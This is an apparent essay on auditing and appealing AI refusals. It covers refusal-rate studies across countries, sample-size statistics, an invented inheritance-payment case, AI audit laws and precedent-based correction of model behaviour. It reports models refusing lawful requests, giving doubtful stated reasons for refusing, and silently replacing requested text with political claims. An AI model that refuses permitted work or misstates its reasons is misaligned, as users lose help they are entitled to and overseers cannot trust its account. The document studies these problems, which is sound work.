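|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
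| Skilled worker (for comparison) | 0 |

GPT-4.1 did not refuse the page on anti-abortion movements in the regular test, but it refused the page in 75 of the 100 repeats. An auditor who had run the test only once would have got the wrong impression. The repeats make it likely that GPT-4.1 really had become more restrictive about abortion.

The stated reasons were often doubtful here too. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. This was the stated reason for refusing the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, but Dai and colleagues counted more than 380 instances in which the model repeated a longer page.

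The refusal rates leave out silent refusals, such as when DeepSeek was asked to repeat a text about Taiwan and instead wrote that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China." Dai and colleagues analysed such answers separately because finding them took too much manual work. They also noticed that GPT-5 often offers a summary or a cleaned-up version instead of refusing outright. Its low refusal rate of 1.2% may therefore partly reflect a change in how it refuses.

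### An audit of inheritance refusals

An equality body in B could use similar methods to test whether estate agents handle foreign inheritance laws fairly. It first has to choose a value to test, here the equal treatment of sons and daughters, because auditors look for different faults. In the same month as the Board's study, the US Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement about AI companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) considers that concern speculative but sees the censorship the Board found as a real problem. A developer could pass an audit for one of these faults and fail an audit for the other, so the equality body's report should name the value it tested.

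The auditor then chooses the laws, which should include A's statute, similar statutes from several regions and religious traditions, and some laws that divide estates equally. Before anyone runs a test, lawyers in B should mark which results B's courts would accept, which they would reject and which are uncertain, so that the auditor can measure whether the agent is right as well as whether it is consistent.

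Next come the paired tests, in which two requests are alike in everything except one feature:

| What differs between the two files | What the agent's answer should do |
|---|---|
| The name of the country, with the same statute | Stay the same |
| Sons get double, or daughters get double | Stay the same |
| The executor has a man's or a woman's name | Stay the same |
| The daughters live in B, or in A | Change if the tie to B decides the case |
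| The daughters object, or have signed an agreement | Change if the objection was the reason to refuse |

The last two rows matter because the public policy exception depends on the facts. An agent that gave the same answer in all five pairs might look fair while ignoring the facts a court would consider.

Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity that differed only in the cities and the word for the government. Models developed in China refused much more often when the request was set in places such as Beijing and Shanghai than in Washington and Atlanta. They refused about as often for invented towns as for the American cities, so they were reacting to China in particular, not to place names in general.

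The auditor should fix the scoring before seeing any answers, with separate labels for open refusals, silent refusals, partial help and payments made as requested. Scorers can be biased too, so it helps to hide the country names from them. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) hid the names from two AI judges and found that this made little difference to the scores. Their test describes an invented attack by one country on another and then swaps the countries. They count it as unequal treatment if a model refuses to analyse the attack in only one version, but not if it refuses both.

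Their study also shows why a test needs controls. Models' answers differed somewhat even when the countries were fictional, and considerably when only the opening sentence of the prompt changed. Swapping the countries added another 1.24 points of difference on a 15-point scale. Without these controls, Abboud and colleagues would have mistaken ordinary inconsistency for political bias.

After repeating the tests, the auditor checks whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. The equality body should decide in advance which differences it will test. AI Watchman has 52 categories, so at the usual 5% threshold an auditor would expect two or three false alarms in every round (52 × 0.05 = 2.6) even if nothing had changed. The auditor should therefore follow up a surprising result with a new test, as happened with the abortion pages.

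Finally, the auditor publishes the prompts, model versions, dates and answers, including results that showed no difference. It should hold back some of the test files. If all of them are public, a developer can train its model to answer those files well, and the next audit will show an improvement even though real heirs get the same answers as before.

### How many requests are enough

Suppose an auditor sends a model 200 independent requests about each group of countries, and it refuses 14% in one group and 34% in the other. The 95% margin of error for the gap is:

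1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86/200 + 0.34 × 0.66/200) = 0.081

The gap is therefore 20 points, plus or minus about 8, so the true figure probably lies between 12 and 28.

Smaller gaps require far more requests. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 14% and 19% at the 5% threshold, each group needs about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.19 × 0.81)/0.05² ≈ 860

The same formula gives only about 68 requests per group for detecting a difference between refusal rates of 14% and 34%. A small audit can find blatant discrimination but may miss a five-point difference. In a service handling 10,000 such estates a year, that difference would mean 500 extra refusals.

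Pairing makes the estimate somewhat more precise. Suppose that in 200 pairs the agent refuses both requests 18 times, only the one about A 50 times, and only the one about C 10 times. That again gives refusal rates of 34% and 14%. Only the 60 pairs with different answers reveal anything about the gap, and the margin falls to about 7 points:

1.96 × √(60 − 40²/200)/200 = 0.071

All these figures assume that each request, or each pair, is independent of the others, but repeats of the same prompt are not independent. The Board sent each model 200 requests for flyers and limericks about each group of countries, using 40 prompts five times each. If a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the four repeats add little information.

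Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ measures how similar the repeated answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Assuming ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2. The 200 requests then give only as much information as about 48 independent ones (200/4.2), and the margin grows from 8 points to about 17. A gap of 20 points would only just be distinguishable from zero. Sending each prompt 100 times instead of five would barely help, because the 4,000 requests would be equivalent to about 50 independent ones. The auditor needs more prompts, written by different people about different estates.

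Combining models doesn't fully solve the problem. Across all ten models, the Board had about 2,000 answers in each group, but each group covered only five countries. Conclusions about restrictive speech laws in general therefore rest on a comparison of ten countries. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between AI models, countries and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.63 times as high for restrictive countries, with a 95% interval from 2.75 to 27.10. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

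Liu and colleagues faced the same limit when they compared four Chinese models with four American ones. The gap between the Chinese models' refusal rate and the American models' was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But there are only 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of those divisions produced a difference at least that large. A convincing result would have required more models rather than more prompts.

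### Access, money and independence

Anyone with an account can test a model by sending it requests, as the Board and Dai and colleagues did. But an outside auditor cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from an operator's hidden instructions, or see how often real users are refused. For the estate software, the equality body would need a test account with the normal instructions and filters switched on, and ideally a sample of refusal records with names removed. Operators and developers should also promise not to suspend an auditor's account because the test files look suspicious.

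Dai and colleagues estimate that running their test weekly on DeepSeek and both OpenAI models would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year in usage fees. Repeating every request 100 times would raise that to more than a million dollars. An auditor can avoid most of this cost by running everything once and repeating only the results that changed, but will then miss refusals on pages that the model happened to answer on the first run.

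A test's funder may influence its results. Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, and the Board tested Meta's Llama 4 Maverick along with other models. According to the Board, Meta had no role in the research, and an outside advisory firm reviewed the study. The published results do not look lenient toward Meta, since Llama's 30-point gap is larger than the average. Publishing each model's results separately lets readers check for this kind of leniency.

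AI judges should also be independent of the models they score. Abboud and colleagues used a Claude model as their main judge, so they left all of Anthropic's models out of the test. A developer's tests of its own models, such as those OpenAI runs against its specification, can be useful but lack this independence.

### Models that change after the test

The Board published its results four months after its tests, and developers have since released newer models. Even a model that keeps its name can change, as GPT-4.1 did within two weeks. An audit report covers one version on one date, so an operator should not cite it as proof that the current version is fair.

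Between full audits, an operator could run a cheaper test whenever the developer updates the model. About 70 varied requests per group are enough to detect a difference as large as the Board's. If the refusal rates change, the operator can call the auditor back or stay on the old version for a while.

Old versions can also stay in use. Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction built into a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) is present in every copy, including copies used abroad. If a company has downloaded such a model to run its estate software, the developer's correction won't take effect there until the company replaces its copy.

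### Whether audit laws cover refusals

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. California and New York do not require them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year from 2028.

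The rules on independence and access would suit an audit of refusals. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents, although the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could avoid this by assigning auditors and charging developers for them.

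But the audit covers catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident involving weapons, serious crimes by an unsupervised model or loss of control. An estate of 900,000 euros is far below the damage threshold. The act's closest provision to refusals requires developers to publish any general restrictions on how people may use a model. The auditor could check that the developer had published them, but would have no duty to test whether the model declines lawful requests that they don't cover. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that only the attorney general can enforce the act, so the heirs could not sue under it either.

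The act may even encourage more refusals. An auditor checking for catastrophic risk wants to see that a model reliably refuses to help with weapons, and has no reason to object if it also refuses harmless work. A developer that prepares only for this audit could make its model more cautious without measuring how this hinders people with lawful requests.

Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audit to the audit required by the EU's Digital Services Act, which is a more promising basis for testing refusals. The EU act requires risk assessments that cover freedom of expression. Once these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function in 2027, an auditor could ask OpenAI whether it had tested for refusals like those the Board found. The act still would not cover the estate software.

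Until a law fills this gap, a public office or law firm that buys an AI agent can require audits in its contract. The terms can allow an outside auditor to test the agent's refusals every year and after each major update, and require the supplier to correct unjustified differences or lose the contract. A relative who uses the software for a single estate lacks the bargaining power to demand this and has to rely on audits that someone else has paid for.

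## Publishing outcomes and changing the rules

An audit can show that an agent refuses too often, and an appeal can show that it wrongly refused to pay one son, but neither changes the model. If the software company files the lawyer's decision without acting on it, the next executor with the same kind of estate will probably get the same refusal.

### How one ruling guides the next

A precedent is an earlier case that later judges use as an example or a rule. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) explains that its special force lies in making judges follow some decisions they disagree with. That force depends on which court made the ruling. In Britain, a Supreme Court ruling can bind the High Court, but not the other way round (*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, 2025). A ruling can lose its force if a court with the power to overrule it does so, or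 if the judges who made it ignored a precedent that bound them.

Only the legal rule that the decision rests on is binding. Judges also make side remarks and don't label which is which. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* adds that the later case must resemble the earlier one in its key facts. The lawyer in B overturned the refusal because the family had almost no connection with B. Another family in A with a bank account in B could rely on that reason, but a family living in B could not.

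Caputo is describing common-law countries. In civil-law countries, a single ruling usually has less influence on later cases, and something like binding precedent may emerge only after a long series of similar decisions.

Publishing a ruling lets later judges look it up, but it does not change a language model. Someone has to turn the lawyer's reason into a rule, put the rule where it will affect the model, and test whether the refusals stop. Someone also has to be obliged to do this, because the lawyer's decision binds only the software company, by contract. The model's developer and every other company that uses the model can ignore it.

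### Where to make the correction

The times below are rough estimates.

| Place | Speed | Reach | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | Hours | One company's customers | The agent may apply the new rule too widely |
| Safety filter | Days | Everyone whose requests pass through it | Some harmful requests get through |
| Behaviour specification | Weeks or months | Nobody, until the developer trains a model on it | The new text may change how people read other rules |
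| Training | Months | Every user of the new version | Behaviour may change on unrelated subjects |

The software company should start by changing its own instructions to the agent, because it can do so the same day and undo the change if it doesn't work. But telling the agent that it does lawful estate work might make it more cautious. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models, of the kind an organisation runs on its own computers, refused more when their prompts set a criminal-law context.

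Changing the filter helps only if the filter caused the refusal, which it did not in this case. When a filter is the cause, raising its blocking threshold lets through every request that scores between the old threshold and the new one. If 30 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones fall in that range, all 40 get through.

A new sentence in the specification changes a model's behaviour only through training, and OpenAI usually writes the specification to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. After the October 2026 revision, OpenAI said it was exploring new training methods to help its models learn the new text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

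Training affects the most people, and its effects are the hardest to control. If a developer trains its model on hundreds of examples of unequal inheritances, the model might also become more likely to draft a job offer that pays women less.

Whoever makes the correction should therefore test cases where the agent ought to go on refusing. Suppose 80 of every 100 estates have no real tie to B, and the agent wrongly refuses 60% of them. In the other 20, B's courts would reject the foreign rule, and the agent correctly refuses 90%. After a correction, the rates fall to 5% and 40%:

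| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful compliance | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 × 0.60 = 48 | 20 × 0.10 = 2 | 50 |
| After | 80 × 0.05 = 4 | 20 × 0.60 = 12 | 16 |

The total falls by two thirds, and complaints would fall even further. But the agent now underpays daughters in 12 estates instead of 2, and the daughters may never find out. The company should rewrite the instruction before announcing success.

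### How OpenAI revises its specification

Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the specification or propose a change, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of it. Changes usually start with public feedback, problems found in testing, new safety policies or new products. Revisions can follow each other quickly, and those of August and October 2026 came about ten weeks apart. OpenAI has put the text in the public domain and keeps the latest version online, but *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the company will not announce every update in a blog post.

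OpenAI argues that written rules restrain it because it has to make any change explicit. It also compares its specification to a constitution. If that comparison holds, the worked examples could serve as case law, since they are often close to a difficult boundary. Mowshowitz objects that many of the examples added in October 2026 have obvious answers and don't show what to do in hard cases. Appeals would supply hard cases that people had disputed.

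OpenAI also sought the public's views for *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each one. A model then ranked the same answers according to the specification, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed some and rejected some.

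The 80% figure partly reflects the ranking model's earlier training on human preference data. All participants could read English, and OpenAI did not ask them whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt public proposals about higher-ranking rules, so the public has the least influence over the strictest refusal rules, which rank highest.

In March 2026 OpenAI released tests of whether its models follow the specification. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if the median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded its own answers, which may explain part of its lead. Guo and Wolfe advise against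 taking the absolute scores too seriously.

The tests average about 2.6 conversations per clause (596 conversations for 225 clauses). They cover everyday, text-only situations. They leave out agents at work, which OpenAI tests internally, so an agent could pass them all and still refuse to pay out the estate.

### Appeal court or lawmaker

The March tests are the part of this process most like an appeal, because they compare a model's answer with a text that anyone can read. A worked example that settles a hard case is a little like a precedent.

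In most of the rest, the party under review makes its own rules. As Newsroom America reports, OpenAI writes the specification, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them. It also chooses the tests and decides which public proposals to accept. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the specification, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the specification, whereas a trial judge who misapplies a statute cannot rewrite it to fix the mistake.

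The son has no way to start this process and get an answer. A modest reform would let an outside reviewer send rulings to the developer. The developer would keep control of its rules, but within 60 days of a ruling it would have to change the specification, schedule a correction in training or publish its reasons for declining.

Outsiders would also need to check that a promised correction was made. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes evidence from a model's behaviour from evidence about the developer's procedures, and finds significant gaps in what is available. An auditor can test the agent on similar estates and count the refusals, but would need the developer's documents to tell whether the developer trained the agent on the new rule or only added a temporary instruction.

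### Guiding models with decided cases

In *Case Repositories* (2023), University of Washington researchers funded by OpenAI proposed building collections of decided cases for AI models. Caputo, who now works with them, explains the method. It starts with real questions, for instance from an online legal advice forum. Legal experts discuss which of several answers an AI should give and what would change their minds, such as learning that many of the people affected are children. A language model then writes versions of the case that differ in those features, and members of the public judge the answers. When Caputo wrote, nobody had yet used the method to train a language model.

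Decided cases can make a vague principle more specific. A model told to be "fair" has to rely on how people used that word in its training text. A set of decided inheritance disputes shows which facts made a difference. But any two cases are alike in many ways, so a model shown ten disputes might conclude that the father's address matters, or the size of the estate. Caputo therefore wants developers to combine principles with cases from varied cultures, including some where two principles conflict.

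In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), Chen and Zhang tested whether past decisions work better than written guidelines. Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities decided whether comments should stay up, and 60 people from two demographic groups rated how toxic posts were. Software found similar past cases, a person or a model marked which ones applied, and the decisions in those cases determined the result. In four of the five groups, this method matched the group's own judgments more often than the guidelines did, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people applied it and 20.8 to 32.9 when models did. The gains were significant only when the precedents were binding.

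This is good evidence that precedents make a group's decisions more consistent with its earlier ones, but not that the earlier ones were right. A community that wrongly removed comments would keep removing similar ones.

A newer experiment found that precedents can also mislead models. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims, along with the written policy and three past cases. In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rental ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved it in three of six tries. When the researchers added three similar but weaker claims marked "deny", the model approved it in none of six. With the same claims marked "approve", it approved all six. Across 65 requests, changing the marks from "deny" to "approve" raised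 the approval rate by 39.1 percentage points.

So one wrong ruling in a collection can lead to others, and a warning doesn't fully prevent this. When the researchers told DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria take precedence, the effect fell from 39.0 points to 21.8.

Showing a model correct rulings can also make its decisions worse. DeepSeek approved 51.5% of requests without precedents, but only 40.0% when shown three strong claims correctly marked "approve". For example, having ten minutes of hot water looked like a minor inconvenience compared with a rental that had no running water. The larger models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no clear tendency to copy the recorded outcomes, but seeing correctly decided cases lowered their agreement with human answers by 19.7 and 15.4 points.

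The estate agent could make a similar mistake. If its collection contains only families with no tie to B, a father who once owned a flat there may look closely connected by comparison, and the agent may refuse.

Much of the contrast between the two experiments may come from how they used precedents. Chen and Zhang's models chose which cases applied, and those cases then determined the result. Yao and colleagues' models were given the cases as background and made their own decisions, on requests deliberately chosen to be borderline. In *Judge AI* (2026), a model given the materials judges use did apply precedent correctly, and it followed the law more closely than human judges had. An operator that wants rulings to guide its agent should therefore supply the rule with each case and have the agent state which ruling it is following. It should also remove overruled cases from the collection,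 since a warning label may not be enough.

### Letting the public write the rules

Anthropic once worked with members of the public to write a constitution for a model. Participants voted on statements through Polis, an online discussion platform, and the constitution included those that won majority support. Caputo points out that the participants had split into two groups and that the constitution left out the smaller group's values. The groups disagreed strongly about, for example, whether AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first.

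The same could happen with inheritance. If most voters dislike A's law, models might refuse to apply it even for families in which everyone accepts it. If most voters support it, models might disregard the daughters' objection. Caputo wants higher-order principles for when to override majority opinion, especially where basic rights are at stake, but admits it is unclear how to build them into a model.

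*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) concludes that its results are evidence against letting language models stand in for the public in policy decisions. Developers may be tempted to use them this way because public deliberation is slow and expensive. Unlike simulated participants, real people have something at stake, such as an inheritance, and can raise points that no developer thought to include.

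### A case report for the estate

A published report has to be short enough for an executor to use and specific enough for a developer to test. For the son's appeal it could look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Facts | A father died abroad, leaving sons and daughters. The family lived abroad, and only a bank account was in B. The father had owned property in B but sold it years earlier and never lived there. The governing foreign law gives a son twice a daughter's share. The daughters objected. |
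| Refusal | An AI agent declined to prepare the payments. It refused in 12 of 20 repeats. The report names the model version and the month. |
| Value relied on | Equal treatment of men and women |
| Outcome | Refusal overturned. The agent prepares the payments after a delay that lets the daughters go to court. |
| Reasons | The unequal shares conflict with equal treatment. The tie to B is too weak for the conflict to be manifest, and B's courts would very probably apply the foreign law. |
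| Rule for later cases | The agent should not refuse to apply a foreign inheritance law only because it favours sons if the family has no substantial tie to B. |
| Left open | Families who live in B, and heirs who are children |
| Rule changed | The operator added the rule to its instructions. The developer has received the ruling and has until a stated date to reply. |
| Test | Refusals in estates without a tie to B fell from 60% to 5%. In estates with a close tie they stayed at 90%. |
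| Valid until | Two years from now, or until B's law changes |

The report puts the rule and the open questions on separate lines, so readers don't have to search for the binding part as they would in a court judgment. The test results show whether the rule changed anything, which a court judgment cannot do. If the developer declines to follow the ruling, the operator should add the developer's reply to the report.

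A company running a large chatbot could not publish a report on every appeal. If it received 100 serious appeals a day and reported only on the one in 50 that raised a new question, it would publish two reports a day, or 730 a year. It should also publish monthly totals for all appeals, with outcomes by subject, because a company that chooses which cases to report can easily choose flattering ones.

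### Privacy, misuse and changing morals

Leaving out names does not always hide a family. Neighbours may recognise the family from a father's death abroad, the flat he sold and his children's quarrel. The report above therefore omits the amounts, the number of children and the country. The reviewer should make facts less specific instead of inventing false ones, because later cases depend on the facts. Publishing reports in batches several months later makes it harder to link them to a recent death. The heirs should see the draft before it is published. If the family would still be recognisable, the reviewer can publish only the rule and the outcome.

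Reports can also help people cheat, just as full reasons can. An executor who reads this one may lie about where a daughter lives, but if the operator notifies every heir, the executor would also have to deceive the daughter. No such check exists for a request about a pathogen, so the reviewer should publish only the subject, the outcome and the number of similar appeals. A collection of detailed reports on refused weapons requests would show readers where the line between allowed and refused requests lies.

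The objection that rulings freeze moral views is harder to answer. Courts can overrule old cases, but a rule that a developer trains into a widely used model affects millions of people before the next appeal. People can also keep a value while changing how they practise it. Caputo mentions that some people take off a head covering to pray while others put one on, both out of piety. A model trained on one group's cases might treat the other group as disrespectful.

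Because the rule expires after two years, someone has to reconsider it even if nobody appeals. A losing heir should also be able to ask for a new ruling when the law or the facts have changed. For contested questions, the operator should keep the rule in its instructions, where the operator can delete it in a day. However, an executor cannot plan around rules that keep expiring. Rules against helping with slavery or genocide should not expire.

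### When a government wants refusals overturned

Suppose country D orders landlords to report every tenant who belongs to a minority religion. A property company asks its AI agent to compile the list, and the agent refuses. The government then sets up an appeals office, which hears the company, reads the record, overturns the refusal with written reasons and orders the developer to retrain the model. This procedure has nearly every feature an appeal should have, but the reviewer is not independent and nobody hears the tenants. Making the review faster or more binding would make it more useful to such a government.

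Governments have taken control of review in this way before. In *Silenced by Design*, a short paper on AI refusals and censorship, El Touny (2026) notes that apartheid South Africa used an act of parliament to move national security cases from the ordinary courts to special courts.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's specification offers some protection, because its ban on persecution and mass surveillance applies to every deployment and should cover the tenant list. Local versions of OpenAI's own consumer products also must not override the specification's more important principles, except to comply with the law. But a government could use that exception to change how ChatGPT treats an inheritance law or criticism of the president.

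The first safeguard is to publish official requests, as the Oversight Board recommends. Secrecy also leads people to suspect official requests where there may have been none. El Touny asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise published material on the military use of AI in Gaza, and it refused, citing "blocked content". Three other chatbots provided summaries. We cannot tell from one user's experience who blocked the content or why, but naming the source of the block would have settled the question. If a country forbids disclosure, the developer can at least state that its reports for that country are incomplete.

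The developer should also apply a ruling based on one jurisdiction's law only in that jurisdiction. It should do this through instructions to the model, never through training, because training would apply the rule to users everywhere. No ruling should be able to order help with persecution, slavery or genocide, even if local law requires it.

Reviewers need protection from both the developer and the government. They could serve a single six-year term, be paid from a fund that the developer finances in advance, and lose their post only if an independent court finds serious misconduct. Where the government controls the courts, the reviewers have to be based in another country. A democratic government could fairly object to foreigners overruling its parliament, so reviewers abroad should uphold a refusal against local law only for that short list of grave wrongs. On other matters, such as inheritance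 rules, they should follow the local courts.

These safeguards cannot stop a government from threatening the developer's staff or blocking its service. If D insists on the list of tenants, the developer may have to leave the country. The tenants would then lose the service too, and the landlords could still compile the list by hand.
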